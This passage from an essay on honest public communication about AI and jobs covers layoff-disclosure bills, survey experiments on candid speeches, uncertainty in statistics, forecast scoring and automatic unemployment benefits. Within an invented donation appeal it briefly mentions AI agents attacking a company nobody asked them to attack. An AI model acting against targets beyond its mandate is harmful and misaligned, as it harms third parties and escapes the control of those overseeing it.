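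State officials could then compare the answers with what the company told investors. If a company made a claim like Jack Dorsey's about Block's tools and then filed a notice that didn't mention software, officials would have good reason to ask why. The comparison would take a clerk perhaps an hour per company. A mismatch wouldn't prove that anyone lied, because a chief executive may be describing a worldwide plan while the notice covers one building. But a signed notice could be valuable evidence for shareholders who believed they had been misled.

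Penalties would work best for claims that the company's own records contradict, such as a claim about a system that was never installed. Fining employers for their opinions about what caused layoffs would mostly favor those with good lawyers. The New York bill gives companies 90 days to correct a violation, and a similar grace period would protect those that made honest mistakes. Matching employers' layoff reports against what they tell investors may lead companies to tell investors less about AI, and the public would lose information it now has.

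Workers could also help check employers' statements, as they could when they petitioned for Trade Adjustment Assistance. A state could let staff or their union attach to the employer's form their own account of which tasks the software does. Unions have reasons to blame AI or to deny its role, so officials would need to investigate disagreements, which would cost more than publishing a form.

Even an accurate layoff notice would miss jobs that disappear without a layoff. A confidential survey is a better way to measure totals, and the Clarity Act would allow the Labor Department to collect its figures through an existing government survey. Companies have less reason to distort their answers if they know nobody will publish them individually. Statisticians can also survey firms that made no layoffs, and link the answers to payroll records to see whether firms that adopted AI later hired fewer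 beginners.

A survey can't expose a particular employer for AI washing, because confidentiality protects dishonest employers too. Executives would still have to guess what would have happened without AI, and the wording of the questions would affect the totals, as it did in the Census Bureau's survey of AI use. The Clarity Act would also give confidential handling only to private companies. Because the department would publish the data behind its reports, a listed company might reasonably worry that readers could identify it. Congress could fix that by extending the protection to all companies.

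### What employers object to

The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, a memo on behalf of more than 3,200 members, makes the fullest case against requiring employers to report AI's part in layoffs. The council argues that companies cannot separate AI's effects from those of market shifts and routine restructuring, and calls the estimates "statistically speculative". It is largely right. The New York bill would add up thousands of guesses about layoffs caused "in full or in part" by AI, and the total could look far more exact than any of them.

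The objection is much weaker against questions about tasks, because an employer should already know who will do the work of the people it dismisses. The state could also publish ranges instead of totals.

The cost of a disclosure law depends on what employers must report. California's employment department expected an earlier version of SB 951 to cost it $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year after that, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). These sums are small for a state with about 18 million payroll jobs, but they leave out the costs to employers. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill partly because of those costs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

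The New York bill would burden employers more than it needs to by also requiring them to describe their objectives for AI, how often they use it, and how they handle sensitive personal data. Legislators could drop those questions with little loss, because the answers wouldn't help anyone count lost jobs and many would add to the council's worry about trade secrets.

The council also predicts a "chilling effect" on adoption. None of the measures that have passed stops a company from using AI or dismissing anyone, so the effect would have to come from embarrassment. A company that wanted to avoid California's "technology displacement" label could stop replacing people who leave, which requires no notice, instead of laying people off. Reported layoffs would then fall, but jobs would disappear just as fast. Counting hires and unfilled posts alongside dismissals, as the Clarity Act would, reduces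 the incentive to do this and lets employers show the jobs that AI created.

Politicians will misuse the counts, quoting gross or net losses as it suits them. They already misuse worse numbers, including a chatbot's estimate of 97 million lost jobs. But a bad official figure can do more damage than a bad campaign figure because it is more persuasive. Anyone who wants to deny that New Yorkers have lost jobs to AI can already cite the state's records, which showed no such losses in their first year.

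## Do voters punish an honest account?

Politicians who pick the convenient layoff count presumably think a careful answer would lose them votes. Suppose the insurer's town has a contested election, and one candidate says that software replaced 80 of the 200 dismissed claims handlers, that the other 120 were dismissed because the insurer lost a client, and that nobody knows how many more jobs will go. Listeners might or might not believe her. Her answer might also change what they think the government should do, how much they trust her, or whether they vote, give money or sign a petition.

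Each of these four outcomes can happen without the others, though people who argue about candour often treat them as one. A handler's neighbour could accept every figure, trust the candidate completely and still not vote.

### Three invented speeches

The closest test so far is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most respondents read a short speech by an invented politician, and a comparison group of 3,304 read none.

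The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and lower wages, with the gains going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the effects uncertain, listed possible gains and losses, and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and why. They could also sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches.

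In the comparison group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to act and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows by how many percentage points each speech changed those shares.

| Speech | Want politicians to act | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

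The optimistic and balanced speeches made people less willing to mobilise, but the pessimistic one did not, so the researchers' conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation is too broad. A politician who wanted signatures would have done best with the pessimistic speech. Out of 1,000 listeners, about 458 would be willing to sign after hearing it, compared with about 415 after the balanced one.

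That gap is not good evidence that voters punish candour. The optimistic speech expressed no doubt and lost nearly as many signers as the balanced one. Someone who decides not to sign after hearing that AI may bring gains as well as losses could simply be less worried. The balanced speech was also a weak example of honesty, because it contained no figures and included a promise to promote AI and protect workers with no explanation of what would happen when those aims conflicted.

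About 43 per cent of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 320 people, or 3 per cent, did so on the website. Of those who signed, 52 per cent signed the balanced petition, 36 per cent the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one. In the comparison group, 16 per cent had said they would sign the balanced petition and 17 per cent the pessimistic one.

The moderate petition therefore did best among the few people who actually signed. The researchers couldn't trace signatures back to the speeches, so nobody knows whether the balanced speech helped. Only about one in 15 people who said they would sign did so. At that rate, the balanced speech's loss of 35 willing signers per 1,000 would mean about two fewer real signatures.

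The change in policy views was also gone about two months later, when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again and found no difference between the groups in demand for action or in support for any particular policy. The balanced speech's four-point effect came largely from Italy, where it was 8.5 points. The effect was 2.8 points in the United States and 0.3 in Germany, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

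### Does this explain the politicians' silence?

Battiston and colleagues asked why party leaders in 2024 hardly mentioned AI in their Facebook posts or election programmes even though most voters wanted action. Part of their answer is that the speeches pulled people towards the middle. The gloomy speech mostly moved optimists and the cheerful one mostly moved pessimists, so a populist party would have struggled to use AI as an issue to set its supporters against everyone else.

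Mainstream parties had a different problem. The pessimistic speech raised support for redistribution and regulation no more than the optimistic one did, so a centre-left party would not have made its usual remedies more popular by frightening voters about AI than by sounding optimistic. The researchers add that nobody yet knew who the long-term losers would be, so parties did not know which voters to appeal to.

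That reasoning fits 2024 better than 2026. According to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), campaigns in 136 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, while Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has reason to exaggerate the change. But *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported a separate analysis that found more than 700 candidates running digital advertisements about data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that pro-AI political funds struggled to turn their spending into victories as Democrats won control of Congress.

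Much of this advertising was about data centres, the cost of living and corporate influence in Washington. Candidates knew whom to court on data centres, because neighbours could point to their electricity bills and the owner plainly gained. People who may lose office jobs in 2029 are much harder to identify. The researchers' point about unknown losers may therefore still explain why politicians say little about displacement, even though they now talk about AI.

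Evidence from parliamentary speeches supports this. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to April 2026. The share connecting AI with work rose from about 0.2 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55 per cent were to encourage or invest in AI and only 2.3 per cent were to compensate workers, a category that included shorter working hours and basic income. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, a pattern also found among well-known American politicians.

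The claim that populists have nothing to exploit when the public is moderate looks weaker. Many candidates in 2026 evidently found that they could use a hostile message. The 2024 experiment had already suggested they might, since the pessimistic speech raised demand for action most and did not discourage people from signing.

It is much harder to tell whether the message won votes. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes a Republican pollster, Brent Buchanan, who found that only 1 per cent of respondents said AI had driven their vote, the lowest of any option. Yet the same respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies among the industries Democrats should crack down on. Someone who voted over an electricity bill might not have described that as voting on AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns,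 said voters were angrier about a world moving out of their control than about any one thing AI had done. An accurate count of lost jobs may do little to address that anger.

### When people accept the facts and keep their views

Telling voters honestly what threatens their jobs may not lead them to choose better remedies. In three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, learning about the threat from automation did not change Americans' views on trade or immigration. Axios reported that it did not make them more likely to support retraining either. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) notes that Zhang's information did change what people believed about the risks of automation.

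That doesn't mean voters punish accuracy, because respondents were reacting to information and had no candidate to reward or reject.

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh found that changing workers' estimates of their own risk of losing a job to automation changed the policies they wanted. Personal relevance does not fully explain why Zhang's results differ, since Zhang also gave some people information about their own jobs.

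Zhang and Anil Menon later tested whether the date attached to a warning matters. In March 2024 they gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when AI would match human abilities, the earliest for 2026, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that only the most distant date, 2060, significantly increased worry about job loss. The researchers suggest people may have found that forecast more credible.

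If they are right, a politician who gives a falsely early date to frighten people may gain nothing by it. But one statistically significant result among several comparisons could be chance, and AI has advanced so much since March 2024 that an early date probably sounds less far-fetched now.

### Balance that flatters

Mentioning both costs and benefits can affect whether people think a firm behaved fairly. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports a March 2022 survey of 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, all of whom read about a manufacturer introducing labour-saving technology.

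One group read a news story that described only the costs, including up to 150 people out of work and lower wages for the rest. Another read a vague summary saying that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices might fall. The third saw four tables of specific gains and losses, which the researchers varied at random. On a fairness scale from 1 to 5, the costs-only group gave the firm's decision 3.23, the group that read the vague summary gave it 3.68 and the group that saw the figures gave it 3.37.

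On average, the tables showed prices falling by about 21 per cent, low-skilled pay falling by a quarter, 67 extra high-skilled jobs and 100 fewer low-skilled jobs. The researchers suggest that people who read the vague summary imagined something better. That is plausible, but the summary also left out the pay cut, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving numbers.

In either case, "some jobs will be lost and others created" is true and sounds balanced, but it can help the firm by leaving listeners with too optimistic a picture. If the candidate in the insurer's town said that 200 jobs were lost and 150 created, she would look more critical of the company, but her account would be fairer.

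People reacted most strongly to prices. The firm's decision scored 3.52 when prices halved and 3.19 when they did not change. An honest account of the insurer's decision would include the $5 each customer saved, although a campaigner for the handlers would have reason to omit it.

None of this changed which policies people supported. Retraining was the most popular policy in all three groups, and limits on trade and skilled immigration were the least popular. People can evidently think a firm acted fairly and still want the government to help the workers it dismissed.

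Arguments about fairness may change policy views when information about risk does not. Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the future of work*, ran an experiment with 2,500 people in Britain. Making them feel more vulnerable to automation left their support for redistribution unchanged or reduced it. Support rose, especially among the better educated, when she added rhetoric that led them to see the resulting inequality as unfair. The rhetoric argued that the rich benefit from automation at workers' expense, according to a summary of the same title by IFOW, a British research institute.

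A speaker can use this argument honestly if its factual claims are true of the case at hand. "It is unfair" is a moral judgement, which payroll records can't disprove, but "the rich took the gains" is a factual claim. The insurer's customers received $10 million in lower premiums, so a speech blaming shareholders would need evidence that they gained too.

### Admitting doubt in numbers and in words

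The best evidence on trust comes from research on official statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

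Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the explicit statement in words lowered it by 0.55. If 100 people who saw the bare figure were ranked from least to most trusting, a typical reader of the range would rank about 44th and a typical reader of the verbal statement about 29th. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the verbal statement lowered it slightly.

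The pattern held even on migration, a subject that divides people. In an experiment using figures on migration to Britain, people with favourable and unfavourable views of immigration reacted to the uncertainty in the same way. In October 2019, the researchers also altered a live BBC News article about unemployment and questioned 1,531 readers. Those who saw 3.9 per cent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results with COVID-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

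Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of doubt. A minister who says "an estimated 50,000 jobs" therefore tells most listeners almost nothing about how uncertain the figure is.

Honest estimates of the jobs lost to AI so far run from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, so it matters whether people trust a figure with a wide range. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, so the top was more than 12 times the bottom. Trust in the figure held up. It fell when people saw the same range without the central figure, though they trusted the civil servants responsible no less. AI researchers have no agreed central figure, but a speaker could give her own best guess, label it as a guess and put the range beside it.

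These findings may not apply to politicians. The sources in the experiments were statisticians and civil servants, whom people may find more believable than a candidate. The figures also described the present or recent past, whereas many of politicians' claims about AI and jobs are forecasts. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people generally dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future.

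### What nobody has tested

No study has yet tested an honest speaker on AI and jobs against a dishonest rival. Each person in the 2024 experiment read one speech, so nobody had to choose between a politician who admitted doubt and one who sounded sure. In a real campaign, the rival might make the honest candidate look weak, but the honest candidate might also gain by showing that a figure the rival used has no source.

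An experiment could ask respondents to vote between two invented candidates, each randomly assigned to give either a range supported by evidence or an inflated figure. Some respondents would learn where the inflated figure came from before voting. To have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference in the vote, the experiment would need about 4,400 people in each of four groups. The total of around 17,600 is roughly 50% more than Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

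The published results don't cover whether people trusted the invented politician or would have voted for him. He also belonged to no party, and party loyalty might matter more than candour, as it seems to in opinions on trade. Supporters might forgive their own candidate for an exaggeration they would punish in an opponent.

Researchers also haven't followed a speaker over time. Admitting doubt may help a speaker years later, when an overconfident forecast has failed and the cautious one has held up, but not if voters have forgotten both. To test this, a study would have to remind some people of what each speaker had said and see whether the reminder changed their trust.

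Experiments also make people read a message closely, while campaigns have to win their attention. Respondents in the 2024 survey could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about the speech they had read. Outside a survey, a careful statement might lose simply because no newspaper quotes it. The Democratic pollsters who had already tested more than a thousand political videos could easily check this. Their sample script claimed that AI would eliminate 75 per cent of jobs, and they could run the same advertisement with a sourced figure.

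## What would an honest account of AI disruption contain?

To test an honest candidate against an exaggerating one, researchers would first have to write the honest speech. The balanced speech in the 2024 experiment is a poor model. Speakers usually distort by leaving out something they could have included, so a better speech can start from the distortions and fill in what is missing.

| An honest speaker states | Distortions this makes harder |
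|---|---|
| How many people, and over what period | Inflation, denial |
| Gross losses as well as the net change | Denial |
| What would probably have happened without AI | Wrong cause |
| Which effects people have observed and which they only expect | Inflation |
| A probability or a range | False certainty |
| What the speaker stands to gain | All of them |
| Who loses, and what help they will get | Denial, false inevitability |
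| A remedy that reaches those people, and the alternatives to it | Misfit remedy, false choice |
| What evidence would change the speaker's mind | False certainty, false inevitability |

### Why each item matters

A forecast of job losses means little unless it gives a period. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a forecast by the bank Goldman Sachs. One in 11 American workers is about 14.5 million people. Losing that many jobs in one year would be a catastrophe. Spread over 15 years, the losses would be just under a million a year, in a country where employers lay off or discharge about 20 million people a year.

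An honest account has to report both gross job losses and the net change in jobs, although new work is harder to count than lost work. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that studies naturally follow existing occupations, so they can miss jobs that AI creates.

Speakers most often skip the comparison with a world without AI. Critics of the Stanford payroll study had pointed to rising interest rates, and *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, cites two papers that support them. Both found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising rates and before ChatGPT appeared. When the payroll researchers added controls for such explanations, they found no notable fall in entry-level employment until 2024. Someone who blames AI for the whole decline since 2022 is therefore probably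 blaming it for two years of decline that had other causes.

An honest account would separate forecasts from facts, because forecasts are easily reported as facts. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added expected productivity gains from AI to its baseline for the first time, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. A legislator who spends the extra revenue is relying on gains that have not yet happened. Daniel Rock, an economist quoted in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, made the distinction clear when he said that he didn't think AI had hit the labour market yet but that he thought it was coming.

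Leaving out a probability can turn an accurate number into a false claim. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists gave a scenario of very rapid AI progress a 14 per cent chance. In that scenario, they expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. "Economists expect AI to eliminate 10 million jobs" would be false because it omits the 14 per cent chance.

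A writer can disclose an interest in a clause. When the economist Anton Korinek helped to organise a warning about AI in July 2026, the press release noted that he was on leave at Anthropic. Readers can disagree about which way that would bias him, but the disclosure lets them consider it.

Anyone who proposes a remedy should also say how much of the problem it would solve. The economists favoured retraining over the other five policies they considered, and 72 per cent supported it. In the rapid scenario, they expected labour force participation to be down by 3.5 percentage points in 2030, and retraining to raise it by one point. Retraining would therefore make up for less than a third of the drop, and a politician who offers it should say what they would do about the rest.

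A speaker who names the evidence that would change her mind can no longer push back the deadline for her prediction. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman thought the wave was only delayed and expected low hiring and low firing to last one more year, which gives readers a date to check.

### A layoff memo, a speech and an appeal

The originals below are inventions, as are most of the figures in the rewrites. The insurer's memo might begin like this:

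> As we embrace the power of AI, we are building a leaner, smarter claims team. Regrettably, 200 roles will be affected.

An honest version would be longer:

> We are dismissing 200 of our 1,000 claims handlers on 30 June. About 120 of them worked for a client that left us in March, and we would have cut those jobs anyway. The other 80 read and sorted forms, which our software has done since January. That split could be wrong by 20 either way. The software saves us about $4.8 million a year in wages, and our directors' bonuses depend partly on costs. We will hire no trainees next year, instead of the usual 30. Everyone who leaves will get six months' pay. If claims take more than ten days to settle this winter, we will have cut too many jobs, and we will offer the jobs back to the people we dismissed.

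The handlers gain most from the rewrite. The 120 whose jobs went with the client can apply to the insurer that won it, and the 80 learn that their kind of work may be disappearing elsewhere too. The remaining staff can check the claim about the software against what they see every day. The company loses a flattering story for shareholders, shows the union which 80 jobs to fight for, makes a promise its lawyers will dislike, and will quickly face trouble over the sentence about bonuses.

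A minister might say:

> AI will create far more jobs than it destroys, and we will retrain anyone who is left behind.

In a country with 15 million workers, the honest version could run:

> We think between 10,000 and 40,000 people have lost their jobs to AI since 2023. Firms building data centres and AI tools have hired about 25,000 people, but few of them are the ones who lost their jobs. Without AI, total employment would probably be about what it is now. I can't promise that this will last. Economists in one survey put the chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030 at about one in seven, and in that case many more people would stop working. Retraining might make up for less than a third of that fall in employment. So if unemployment reaches 5.5 per cent, people who have run out of benefits will get 13 more weeks, without a vote and without having to prove that AI was to blame. I want AI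 investment and I will claim credit if it goes well, so I ask you to judge me by the statistics office's figures. If our estimate of jobs lost passes 100,000 by the end of 2028, I will have been wrong about the scale, and I will bring parliament a new plan.

Her opponents will quote "40,000" and leave out the rest. The extra 13 weeks of payments she has committed to would also cost $520 million if 100,000 people each drew $400 a week. But her speech will still hold up after a bad year, and the workers have a commitment that takes effect before the losses come. American workers lacked that after NAFTA, when compensation depended on a later vote.

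The advocate's appeal is the hardest to rewrite, because it depends on fear:

> Experts agree that AI could wipe out humanity within years. This is our last chance to stop it. Give today.

An honest advocate could write:

> No AI system has caused a catastrophe, but in July AI agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. I think there is about a one in ten chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with disastrous results. That is a judgement, and some well-informed people put the chance much lower and others much higher. We want outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and the government to have the power to block dangerous training. Those rules would delay some useful products, perhaps including medicines, and would not cover small models that anyone can download. We raise more money when people are frightened, so please check what we tell you.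 If evaluators spend three years inside the companies and find that agents reliably stop when told to, I will lower my estimate and say so. Please give today.

The one in ten is close to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's revised estimate. It gives readers a specific claim to dispute, and nobody can fairly call the appeal a hoax. But "by 2070" sounds remote, and donations might fall. The advocate also has to choose how to present the risk. A 10 per cent chance spread evenly over 44 years is about one in 420 each year, which sounds much milder. She might reasonably reject that version, since she doesn't think the risk is spread evenly.

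### Words with fixed meanings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has tried to standardise how scientists express doubt. ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) describes the IPCC's two scales. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. The likelihood scale has seven, from "virtually certain" (99 to 100 per cent) down to a category for chances of 1 per cent or less. IPCC authors use the likelihood scale only when they can quantify a finding.

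Separating likelihood from confidence would help in describing AI disruption. A speaker could have high confidence that no wave of layoffs had occurred by autumn 2026 and only medium confidence that AI had cut hiring of young programmers. She could also call a tenfold rise in AI layoffs "unlikely" while admitting low confidence in that estimate because little evidence supports it.

Readers, however, don't take the words as the panel means them. The panel uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" to mean one below 10 per cent. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study in 17 languages in which almost 11,000 people read sentences from the reports and said what probabilities they thought the words meant. In all 25 samples, people's answers were much closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended.

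Printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", improved understanding in every sample. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that only 40 per cent of people gave matching percentages even when they saw the figures. Budescu suggested to them that some readers were mixing in their own views of the climate. He also recommended changing the definitions to suit ordinary usage. In Australian and British samples, definitions based on how Americans used the words matched about 40 per cent of readers' answers, compared with 26 per cent for the panel's own definitions.

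*Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) notes criticism that the panel's authors applied the framework inconsistently in their fifth assessment. Politicians, who have no reviewers, would surely do worse. Ordinary speakers should simply state the number instead of using the panel's system.

### Forecasts with a date and a score

People can state a probability without consequence if nobody checks it later. Forecasters check theirs with a penalty called the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.81 and a forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04.

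The penalty rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but announces *q*, her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on what she announces, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. A campaigner who believes there is a 20 per cent chance of a jobs crisis expects a penalty of 0.16 if she says so, and 0.52 if she says 80 per cent to alarm people. The penalty encourages honesty only if she cares more about her score than about causing alarm. A single forecast is also weak evidence of anyone's skill.

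The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026), from the forecasting website Metaculus, gave a median forecast on 5 December that American employment would be 2.2 per cent lower in 2035 than in 2025. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from a fall of 11.3 per cent to a rise of 4.5 per cent. On a separate question, which assumed that AI stopped improving on standard tests, the median was a rise of 0.7 per cent.

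The gap of 2.9 points, or about 4.7 million jobs, is a rough forecast of what further AI progress will do to employment, and few speakers on any side offer even that much. It is rough because different numbers of people answered the two questions, and because a stall in AI might coincide with a crash in AI investment. The site's forecasts for 2027 will give an early indication of how good its forecasters are, though luck will account for much of how well they do in a single year.

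A public bet does the same job more simply. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson bet his colleague Robert Gordon that American productivity outside farming would grow by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth had averaged 1.1 per cent in the 2010s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by a friend and business partner of Brynjolfsson. Professional forecasters have since moved in his direction, raising their median forecast for the next ten years from 1.3 per cent in 2023 to 1.8 per cent in early 2026, according to *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026). The terms of the bet are exact, but they don't mention AI, so Brynjolfsson could win because something other than AI raised productivity.

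### Asking many economists at once

A speaker can usually find an expert who agrees with them. Citing a survey of experts makes such selective quotation harder, provided the speaker quotes the question as well as the answer. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports a May poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, and Hiring Lab questioned a different panel in July. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) summarises the newest survey, which the Financial Times and Chicago's business school conducted among macroeconomists and which is dated 30 November.

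| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, October 2025 to February 2026 | How likely is very rapid AI progress by 2030? | 14% on average |
| Clark Center, May 2026 | Will AI substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years? | Under 10% agreed, a quarter disagreed, almost two thirds were uncertain |
| Hiring Lab, July 2026 | What will AI do to US employment over the next year? | 52% expected at least a mild drag, 35% a gain, 13% no effect |
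| FT and Chicago Booth, November 2026 | What is likeliest to cause the next recession? | A collapse in AI spending |

A pessimist could accurately report that most economists in one panel expect AI to reduce employment, and an optimist that fewer than one in ten in another expect it to raise unemployment much. The panels were asked different questions, so both results can hold. AI could slightly reduce employment next year without substantially raising unemployment over ten years.

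The averages also hide disagreement about software development, the best-studied occupation. It appeared on both lists when Hiring Lab asked which jobs AI would hurt most and which it would help most. The economists who gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance answered before most of 2026's advances, so that figure may be too low.

The November answer adds the danger that people could lose work because AI disappoints investors, even if it replaces nobody. Both sides of the jobs argument tend to leave this out. Most respondents saw little risk of a recession soon, and their most common guess for the start of the next one was 2029 or later.

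### Compensation that starts by itself

A promise to help displaced workers is easier to believe when it no longer depends on the person who made it. Senator Bennet's office (2025) described a plan under which Washington would pay for 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits in a state whenever any of three conditions held:

- The state or national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, is at least 5.5 per cent.
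- The national three-month average is at least 0.5 points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.
- At least 5 per cent of workers covered by unemployment insurance are claiming it.

*What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that national unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. The national rate would therefore not have met either of the first two conditions. If the lowest three-month average turned out to be 4.1 per cent, the second condition would be met at 4.6 per cent.

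Workers wouldn't have to prove that AI took their jobs, the kind of proof that made Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) so hard to get. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes this case, arguing that coders don't need their own version of TAA. The timing could also suit AI layoffs, since Goldman's research suggests that companies save automation layoffs for downturns.

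The weakness is that AI's harm may not show up as unemployment. In the economists' rapid scenario, labour force participation falls to 59.1 per cent by 2030 and unemployment reaches about 6 per cent. Of every 1,000 adults, roughly 42 fewer would have work than in late 2025, but only seven more would count as unemployed. The other 35 would have left the labour force, some because of ageing. A trigger set at 5.5 per cent unemployment would still go off, but unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings, so it would not help graduates who had never been hired.

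New York legislator Alex Bores proposed triggers aimed directly at AI. His "AI Dividend" would start payments after a lasting fall in labour-force participation, a squeeze on wages in exposed industries, or productivity gains without matching job growth, according to Particle.news' *New York Candidate Unveils ‘AI Dividend’ Tied to Measured Job Loss*. These triggers would catch more of the harm, but participation also falls as a population ages, and somebody has to decide how to measure which industries are exposed. Lobbyists would soon press for the measure they preferred. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they disagreed most about the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers.

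Some critics oppose any new scheme. The New York Post opinion piece *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026) says that Washington already spends $1.2 trillion a year on more than 90 means-tested programmes, and warns of a repeat of pandemic-era fraud. This is a stronger argument against creating a new payment for people harmed by AI than against paying an existing benefit for longer, though existing benefits attract fraud too.

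### Who publishes the numbers

Automatic payments, scored forecasts and the minister's promise all rely on official statistics. They also give governments a new reason to interfere with those statistics, because a tenth of a percentage point on the unemployment rate could decide whether the treasury pays out.

On 1 August 2025 Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier the bureau had reported weak hiring in July and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump said the numbers were rigged and gave no evidence. Career staff compile the figures and routinely revise them because many employers answer the survey late. Trump then nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had criticised the bureau, but the White House withdrew the nomination that autumn.

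The bureau kept publishing bad news. In September 2025 it estimated that employers had added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March than it had first reported. In December 2026 it published November's unexpected fall in jobs and revised earlier months down. That is good evidence that staff have not been distorting the headline figures, but it can't rule out subtler pressure, such as through decisions about which surveys to fund.

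People have reason to discount even accurate good news if they think a president will sack officials who report bad news. Trump's dismissal of McEntarfer therefore made the fall in unemployment to 4.0 per cent less useful to him than it should have been. McEntarfer has since co-written the SIEPR brief, which concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small. She has no obvious motive to favour the administration that dismissed her, so the fact that this finding suits it is a reason to take the finding seriously.

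A president can end the commissioner's four-year term early without stating a cause, and Congress could protect the post better by requiring one. Private data offer a partial check. Brynjolfsson's team and the payroll company ADP track 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations, and their dashboard showed employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4 per cent a year. But ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, and a private company can stop publishing at any time.

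### Objections to candour

A short message need not exaggerate, even if, as campaigners often say, only simple messages move people and nine requirements are too many for a slogan. In July 2026 Brynjolfsson, Korinek and two others released an open letter called "We Must Act Now", which is four sentences long according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). It says that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and mentions both large-scale job displacement and higher living standards. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the letter started with more than 200 signatories and was approaching 2,000 within days, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

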